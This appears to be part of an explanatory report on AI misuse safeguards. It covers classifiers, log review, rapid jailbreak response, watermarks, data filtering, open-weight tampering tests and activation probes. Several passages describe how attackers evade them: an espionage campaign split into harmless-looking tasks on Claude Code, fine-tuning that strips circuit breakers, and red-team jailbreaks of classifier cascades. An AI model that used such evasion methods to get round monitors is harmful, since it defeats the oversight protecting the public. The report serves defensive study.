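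OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies to a text at once and got credit for the text only if it applied them all correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from, 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner, the best of the four, still made at least one mistake on nearly half the texts. On the test set from OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper, gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner performed nearly the same.

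A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better, especially on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their trained classifiers stopped more attacks than a larger model with written instructions. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. OpenAI often begins with a strict policy and a lot of reasoning, then relaxes the policy as it learns how people use the new model.

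The written reasoning helps a developer see why the classifier made a mistake, but it can contain rules not in the policy, so a plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct verdict. As with Llama Guard, the published weights protect only the services of companies that choose to use them.

### Reviewing the logs

Real-time checks have a second or two to judge each answer, while later review can take hours and compare many conversations. There are several ways to choose which conversations to review.

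Reviewing a small random sample of conversations can catch persistent misuse. A developer that reviews 1% of conversations has a 1% chance of seeing any particular one, but an 87% chance of seeing at least one of 200 from the same project. To cover more, a developer can have a model summarise the logs. Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) describes a system that summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns that no single interaction shows. For example, thousands of similar clicks on advertisements can be fraud even though one click is harmless.

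People may spread such work over many accounts, so developers also look for links between them, such as shared payment details, network addresses or unusually similar prompts. Linking accounts lets a developer judge the whole operation and close all its accounts together. These links can be mistaken, since colleagues in one office also share a network address.

Anthropic gave a detailed example in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). In September 2025, it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using it to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group had divided the operation into small tasks that could pass for legitimate work,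 so the harm was much easier to see across the whole operation than in any one request.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the affected organisations. It also used what it learned to improve its classifiers. But the attackers had already succeeded in a small number of intrusions. Monitoring ended the campaign on Claude and gave Anthropic evidence that it could not have got from a blocked prompt. It could not undo the intrusions or stop the group from moving to another model. If the group had run its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer would have had no activity to review.

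The prospect of a ban may also deter some people, particularly those who would have to put their real identity at risk. Nobody can count the attempts prevented this way, and the threat probably deters state hackers much less than curious amateurs. People who lose an account can buy or steal another, though each replacement takes time and money.

### From one attack to a new filter

A developer that finds a new jailbreak in its logs has to stop it from working again. Blocking the exact wording is easy, but attackers will change it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed training a filter on many imitations of the attack, an idea behind the retraining schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI later adopted. They doubted that anyone could build a safeguard that resists every jailbreak, noting that people had broken the circuit breakers defense within hours of its release,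 so they suggested that developers aim instead to notice new attacks and adapt quickly.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its inputs. The procedure was:

1. Take one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model describe the strategy and write about 1,000 similar attempts aimed at other harmful requests.
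3. Train the filter on these attempts together with harmless conversations.
4. Set the threshold so that the filter blocks no more harmless text than before.
5. Test it on new attacks of the same kind, and on variants that the attackers might invent in response.

Of the five ways tested to use the imitations, training the input classifier on them worked best. It reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of new variants by 93.6%. Having a model write text-matching rules worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against variants. Refusals of harmless questions increased only slightly. Writing more imitations of each attack helped far more than using a more capable model to write them.

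The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. In practice this is the hard part, because attackers with a good jailbreak have a strong incentive to keep it secret. OpenAI's rapid remediation team for ChatGPT agent therefore used three sources to find jailbreaks: social media and other public places, a bounty for researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and suspicious biology questions in real traffic. When a report came in, the team checked that the attack could be repeated and that the monitors had missed it, then updated the monitors or asked for the model to be retrained.

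Rapid response works best against misuse that takes months, since even a quick patch comes too late to stop someone who needed only one answer. Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 is also strongest if misuse takes that long.

### Contracts that forbid keeping the data

Reviewing logs requires a developer to keep what people wrote, which can include medical questions, business plans and other people's secrets. Employees may read these records, thieves may steal them and courts may demand them. In 2025 the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI objected that this put its users' privacy at risk.

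The demand did not affect customers with a zero data retention contract. Under such a contract, OpenAI deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review them. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need such terms to meet their own obligations.

Real-time monitors still run for customers with zero retention. For GPT-5, OpenAI screened these customers' traffic for dangerous biology as it passed through, and could act on what it found. But as of August 2026, its systems for these customers still checked each interaction separately, so they could not detect a project that someone had divided into harmless-looking parts.

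The two leading developers first responded in different ways. From June 2026, Anthropic required businesses that used its new model Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing. Under this system, the customer stores the conversations on its own servers, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks examine related conversations together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any danger. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text, for example to appeal against a ban.

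Anthropic soon softened its 30-day requirement. It planned to let businesses with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers, and to exempt eligible businesses until this option was ready. Both companies thus moved towards keeping records that their own staff cannot freely read.

This restores only some of the lost protection. If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, then unless the customer shares the conversation, its staff cannot tell whether the alarm was false or use the attack to train a new filter. A customer who is misusing the model is unlikely to share it. OpenAI also has to trust that the customer's storage contains a complete record. Alternatively, OpenAI's rules for its programming interface allow it to make particular models unavailable under zero retention.

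### Marking text with a watermark

Account monitoring ends when a text leaves the service. A watermark can help someone who later finds the text, perhaps a fake review or a fraudulent email, to work out whether a particular model wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works while the model is choosing each token:

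1. The model gives every possible next token a score, as usual.
2. A program uses a secret key and the previous token to pick a random part of the vocabulary, say 25%, as the "green list". The list changes at every step.
3. The program adds a small amount to the scores of the green tokens and then chooses the next token as usual, so green tokens appear more often than they otherwise would.

Readers don't notice, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. Someone with the key can rebuild the green lists and count how many tokens were on them, without having the model. If a text has T tokens, g of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is:

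- z = (g − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green tokens above what chance would give, and the bottom line is how much that number typically varies. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 80 are green. Without a watermark, about 50 would be green (25% of 200), and the typical variation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. So z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. About 1 unmarked text in 450,000 would reach 80 green tokens.

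The test needs a fairly long text. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the share is the same 40%, but z is only 2.4, and more than 1 in 100 unmarked texts would score as high. The mark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or a famous quotation. A user can weaken it further by paraphrasing. A positive result shows only that the text probably came from a system using that key. To find out who requested it, the developer needs its logs or a separate key for each user. The watermark therefore helps investigators after the event but does not make a dangerous answer less useful to the person who asked for it.

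Google has used a related watermark, SynthID, on text from its hosted Gemini models since 2024. The method doesn't carry over to open weights because the weights only produce the scores. A separate program changes the scores and chooses the tokens, and anyone who runs the model can use a program that leaves out the green list. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues taught models to imitate watermarked text, so that the weights themselves favoured the green tokens, but fine-tuning the models on ordinary text removed the watermark.

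## From August 2025: keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data

Watermarks, account bans and output classifiers stop working once someone runs their own copy of a model, and a little fine-tuning had restored most of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids both problems in principle. If the data contains nothing about a subject, the model has no knowledge of it for a jailbreak to extract. OpenAI had filtered the training images for DALL·E 2, but nobody outside the large companies knew how well filtering worked for dangerous text.

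*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first published in August 2025, compared language models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models. One of them, Stella Biderman, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford such experiments but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

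### The filter and the models

The filter looked for biology related to weapons, as defined by WMDP, the test that Li and colleagues had built for unlearning. It worked in three steps:

1. A language model read the 24,453 papers in WMDP's hazardous biology collection and listed terms typical of them, about 6,000 in all.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and passed those with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of the total.
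3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as hazardous.

A keyword search takes almost no computation but makes crude mistakes. For example, it may flag a leaflet about covering your cough because the leaflet mentions pathogens. The classifier corrects some of these mistakes, and because it processed less than a tenth of the documents, it used about 0.8% as much computation as training the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same work, gives the number of documents as over 400 million.

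The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed everything the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used more high-quality and specialised text. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where it added the classifier, removed 4.96% of the documents and replaced them with documents that the classifier had cleared. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of what the keyword search caught in that stage as harmless.

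Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in what they learned came from the filter.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate knowledge, because a model may guess the answer from the way the options are written. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that were easy to guess and added a version in which the model never saw the options listed together. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. They showed no clear loss in general knowledge or reasoning, though EleutherAI mentions a slight fall on MMLU with the strong filter. EleutherAI was surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

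However, even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Filtering kept a small model from learning dangerous knowledge, but a small model can learn much less of it than a leading model knows.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and had proved unreliable in earlier tests.

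The circuit breakers failed after a small amount of this training, and the models soon matched the unprotected model's scores. The filtered models learned from the papers but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end of the attack. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so the researchers describe the improvement as more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also disabled the circuit breakers but restored no dangerous knowledge in the filtered models. Honest users who fine-tune a model might therefore remove circuit breakers by accident, which is less of a risk with filtering.

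An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's training, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of this kind may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but hope that good training texts will be hard to find. WMDP was already expensive to make, and a collection that taught real weapons work would need rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good a collection has to be before fine-tuning on it works. Language models can also do some of the sorting and labelling, as they did for this study, so the cost of making a collection may fall.

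EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, and does not expect the model to withstand unlimited training on good data. Filtering would stop people who have a computer but no suitable texts to train on.

### Dangerous information from outside the model

A model can use hazardous information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous papers, then tested models on each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. An AI agent with a search tool can find such papers itself, so a user may not have to supply them.

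Circuit breakers are useful here because they react to the forbidden subject wherever the information came from. The team therefore combined the two safeguards.

| Attack | Circuit breakers alone | Filtering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Resist | Resists | Resist |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Soon fail | Loses some ground, but stays below the unfiltered model | Better than either alone |
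| Relevant text supplied with the question | Resist | Fails | Resist |
| Fine-tuning and supplied text together | Fail | Fails | Fail |

As the last row describes, a serious attacker would fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its circuit breakers, then give it a search tool to supply the missing knowledge.

In 2025 the researchers thought the weakness might matter little in practice, because anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. By autumn 2026 one of them no longer found this convincing, because AI agents had become so useful to people who already had the skills and sources that facts were no longer the main thing a model could contribute. On this view the original paper was too optimistic, and open-weight developers need safeguards that prevent a model from reasoning about a subject as well as recalling facts about it. No method that does this has survived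 fine-tuning.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be an advantage. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could filter the model's training data and keep dual-use papers in a separate database, available only for trusted users' requests. The student with the dying virus could then get a full answer once the developer had vetted her.

Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the target is precise knowledge. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, but a model needs no unusual knowledge to be abusive or agree to help with fraud.

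### Would it work on a leading model?

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier, trained in the same way as the ones that guard Claude, to remove text about CBRN weapons before training. Filtering lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. Scores for prose, code and harmless science did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

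They also found that a filter's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to how well it works on real data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, was the best of their classifiers at sorting artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on the real data, the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may discover such a problem only after paying for a full training run.

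The best evidence on scale comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they filtered out medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a few words in a harmless document can teach a model something. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English texts. In one version of token filtering, the flagged words stay in the text, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the more effective version, a blank marker replaces them.

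Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with token filtering, this was one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it. With document filtering, it was about one-thirtieth. On this measure, both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

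Filtering was also harder to undo than RMU, the unlearning method from 2024. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the largest models' medical knowledge after the better form of token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how finely the developer filters. Larger models also relearned the subject with less data relative to their original training, which favours the attacker as models grow.

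Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained. Three disagreements remain about what filtering the training data would do at that size.

A model with good general chemistry might work out much of what a filter removed from its training data, as the original chemists did. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models combined facts scattered across their training data into knowledge that no single document contained. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests the opposite, but they tested whether models could predict medical text and answer medical questions. They did not test whether a capable model, given hours to reason, could reconstruct a missing procedure, and their models were too small to show this anyway.

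**Filtering can damage a model's useful knowledge of biology.** In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but didn't affect other subjects. Anthropic, which is more pessimistic, considered filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons but decided to rely on its classifiers instead. Removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect, and Anthropic thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists. It expected search tools to weaken the safeguard further. Classifiers are also easier to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

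Supporters of filtering reply that Anthropic has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully it filtered or whether it replaced what it removed with harmless biology. Doing so prevented most of the loss in the *Deep Ignorance* models. A company that hosts its models could also train one on filtered data for the general public, then teach the missing material to a copy for registered scientists. These are good reasons to keep experimenting with filtering, but Anthropic's decision makes sense for a company that hosts its models and already has classifiers. An open-weight developer cannot make the same choice, because its users can run the model without the classifiers.

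**Hacking.** Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it. The first substantial evidence from a leading model, in October 2026, was discouraging.

### Moonshot's cybersecurity filter

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, removed cybersecurity data while making Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming material. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the later training texts and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, and removed both.

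Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version that had kept the data. Each task was to use a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, to run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still completed most of the tasks. It also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

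This tested filtering only in the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so the filtering could not remove what K3 already knew. A model that never saw any security material might do worse. But the result is consistent with the worry that a model good at programming needs little security training to become fairly good at hacking.

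### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer that can't be sure its filter worked can test what an attacker would get from the model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. It had filtered the training data to remove hazardous biology. But Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own research found the filtering ineffective, and OpenAI did not say how much data it had removed.

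OpenAI assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model for harm, so it first fine-tuned the model itself, trying to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to making biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on exercises in which an agent has to break into practice systems. It then compared these altered versions with other hosted and open models.

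The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. It might have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

This kind of test doesn't depend on refusals or filters surviving. The model could also search the web, so the test covered the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues had found in filtering. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. They warn that without such tests, a developer may miss a real danger or add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation.

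The result still depends on how hard OpenAI tried and on the methods it had in 2025. Someone may later find a better way to fine-tune gpt-oss or give it better tools, and OpenAI cannot recall the model. The larger version had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The altered model was weaker than o3, but that is not very reassuring because o3 had already outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The comparison shows that the model was below OpenAI's threshold, but not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

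### Marginal risk

The comparison with existing open models rests on an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. If people can get equally good explanations from a search engine or an earlier open model, withholding a new model prevents little misuse and deprives researchers and companies of a useful tool. On this argument, a new open model should be judged by its marginal risk, and its developer should not have to show that it is harmless.

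The argument is sound for a single release, but when every developer uses it, small increases in risk can add up because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each make an attacker 10% more capable, and every developer decides that 10% is too little to matter, the attacker ends up about 2.6 times as capable, though nobody decided to allow that. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger would avoid this, but one developer might then hold back a model while others release similar ones.

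Moonshot made a related argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it claimed that the model was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

This sets a looser standard than OpenAI's comparison with other open models. A hosted model with classifiers and account monitoring may offer a criminal much less help than a somewhat weaker model without those safeguards. An open release can therefore add considerable danger even if the model is no more capable than the best existing one.

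### Open-weight safeguards in 2026

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without its filter, which few developers have done. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering, and that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computation the filtering used. Without these details, nobody can explain why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* and apparently failed for gpt-oss.

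The safeguards in the released models can also be weak before anyone tampers with them. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks in these tests.

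Researchers have proposed other built-in safeguards, but none are ready. One is to train a model to believe false information about hazardous procedures, so that its help with them would be useless. Casper and colleagues report that such false beliefs are hard to instil reliably and at scale, and can affect the model's other knowledge.

Governments may add their own requirements. Baptista reports that a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment in late October.

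### How far open models trail hosted ones

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. By mid-2026 the size of the gap depended greatly on the measure used. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But The Decoder (2026) noted that K3 was far behind the leading models in cybersecurity and mathematics, despite its scores on popular benchmarks.

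UK AISI and CAISI measured the gap in cybersecurity with the hosted models' outer safeguards switched off. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The strongest hosted models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In another, models had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest hosted models reached step 28.5 on average, K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, reached step 11.

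On the more hopeful reading, hosted safeguards give defenders time during this gap. While only hosted models have a dangerous skill, classifiers and bans can keep most criminals from using it, and defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. By the time an open model catches up, defenders may have fixed the flaws that are easiest to exploit. Filtering the training data of open models would lengthen this period a little, even if fine-tuning eventually restores the skill.

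The less hopeful reading is that an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best hosted models managed six or seven. But an attacker with their own copy of K3 can keep trying without the risk of a provider closing their account. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks without human guidance once someone has given it a way in, though the simulation had no active defenders. The safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT can't prevent attacks at that level, because an attacker can use K3 instead.

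Either reading can be right, depending on the danger. A delay of a few months is valuable to a large software company, which can fix a flaw and send the fix to its users in that time. It helps much less at a hospital that still runs software nobody maintains. Biology is harder still, because a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders can take years, and an open model that crossed the threshold would remain available throughout.

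## January 2026: screening with the model's own activations

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model, mostly because one of them processed every conversation in full. The main model had already processed the same text, computing activations that it used once and discarded. In January 2026, two papers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, showed how a developer can use those activations to screen all its traffic at very little cost, reserving the expensive classifiers for the few exchanges that need them.

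### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Sharma and colleagues, begins with the weaknesses of their earlier system. That system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, and neither saw both. Further red-teaming found attacks in which the request looked harmless until the model began to respond, and others in which the answer looked harmless without the request. Such attacks also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces the model's competence even less.

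Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. It first checks the user's message alone. Then, as the model answers, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far, reusing its earlier computations. The team did not need to train a new classifier, because its existing input classifier worked well when given the answers too. But the input classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so using it on answers increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

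To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered red-teamers rewards for attacks that got answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across the campaigns in the paper. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

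This is half the rate, but it is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The red-teamers' own estimates of their effort also suggest that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the old system got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

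### What a cascade costs

Sharma and colleagues recovered the extra cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Its cost is:

- cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Anthropic's first stage was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. The team also switched to a newer second-stage classifier that cost a third as much to run. Altogether, the safeguards cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier had.

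A cascade can save this much because its first stage only sends exchanges for a second look and does not refuse any. It can flag one exchange in ten without harming users, whereas refusing that many would ruin the product. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a case to a manager.

The cascade has more false negatives than either stage alone, because the second stage only checks what the first stage flags. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 93%. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its red-teaming records. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent have a similar structure, but their first stage only decides whether an exchange concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get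 harmful help, so it need not pass on ordinary biology questions.

Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, or 0.0088 per thousand, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. They needed 33 hours on average to find one. None of the attacks submitted for the bounty got all eight questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of how well the system resists individuals seeking a reward than of how well it resists a skilled, well-equipped team.

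The cost formula also shows that most further savings have to come from the first stage. Passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce the total cost only from 0.43 to 0.38. With 10% still passed on, halving the cost of the first stage would reduce the total to 0.27, and a first stage that cost nothing would reduce it to 0.10.

### The linear probe

A linear probe comes close to costing nothing. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned number and adds up the results. If ψₜ is the list of activations for token t, the probe computes:

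- zₜ = w · ψₜ + b
- pₜ = σ(zₜ)

The list w holds the probe's own weights, one for each activation, and the constant b moves all the scores up or down. Training the probe means finding w and b. The function σ converts the score zₜ into an estimated probability of harm, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues compare the computation required using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

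Anthropic had tried probes before. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. For the new system, the team improved the probe considerably by changing its training in two ways.

One was to smooth the scores. A single odd token in a harmless text can produce a high score, so the probe averages each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

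- z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces this formula. This running score moves part of the way towards each new zₜ, so the system only has to store one number instead of the last 16.

The other change was to the loss. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one of them turns to nerve agents. An ordinary loss would reward the probe for calling that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a probability of about 50%, even though nothing is wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues instead weighted the tokens unequally:

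- loss = the sum of kₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)) over all tokens
- kₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / the sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens

The label y and the penalty BCE are the same as in the 2025 system's loss. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose an exchange has three tokens with smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 3. Their weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, because the first two tokens have so little weight. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the third token, which is the false alarm. This loss suits a system that stops an answer at the first high score, and it worked better than the one the team used in 2025.

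The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when it used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and it did worse with fewer layers. It was better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as good as the second, but it flagged more harmless science questions. That would inconvenience the student with the dying virus if the probe made the final decision.

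The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers, which makes it useful as an additional layer. Its scores were less closely correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers' scores, and used less compute.

Anthropic suggests that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's text more easily than its internal states. This is plausible, but other research gives some reason for caution about how much the internal states add. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original conversation,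 while others read those the same model produced from a paraphrased or reformatted copy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using the original activations improved the score by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The monitors were not looking for misuse and were more elaborate than a linear probe, so the result may not apply to misuse probes. If it does, the main advantage of reading the original activations is that the model has already computed them.

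### The finished system

In Anthropic's final design, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no computation, the formula puts the system's computation at about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Sharma and colleagues report. The system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

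| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Cost relative to the old system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
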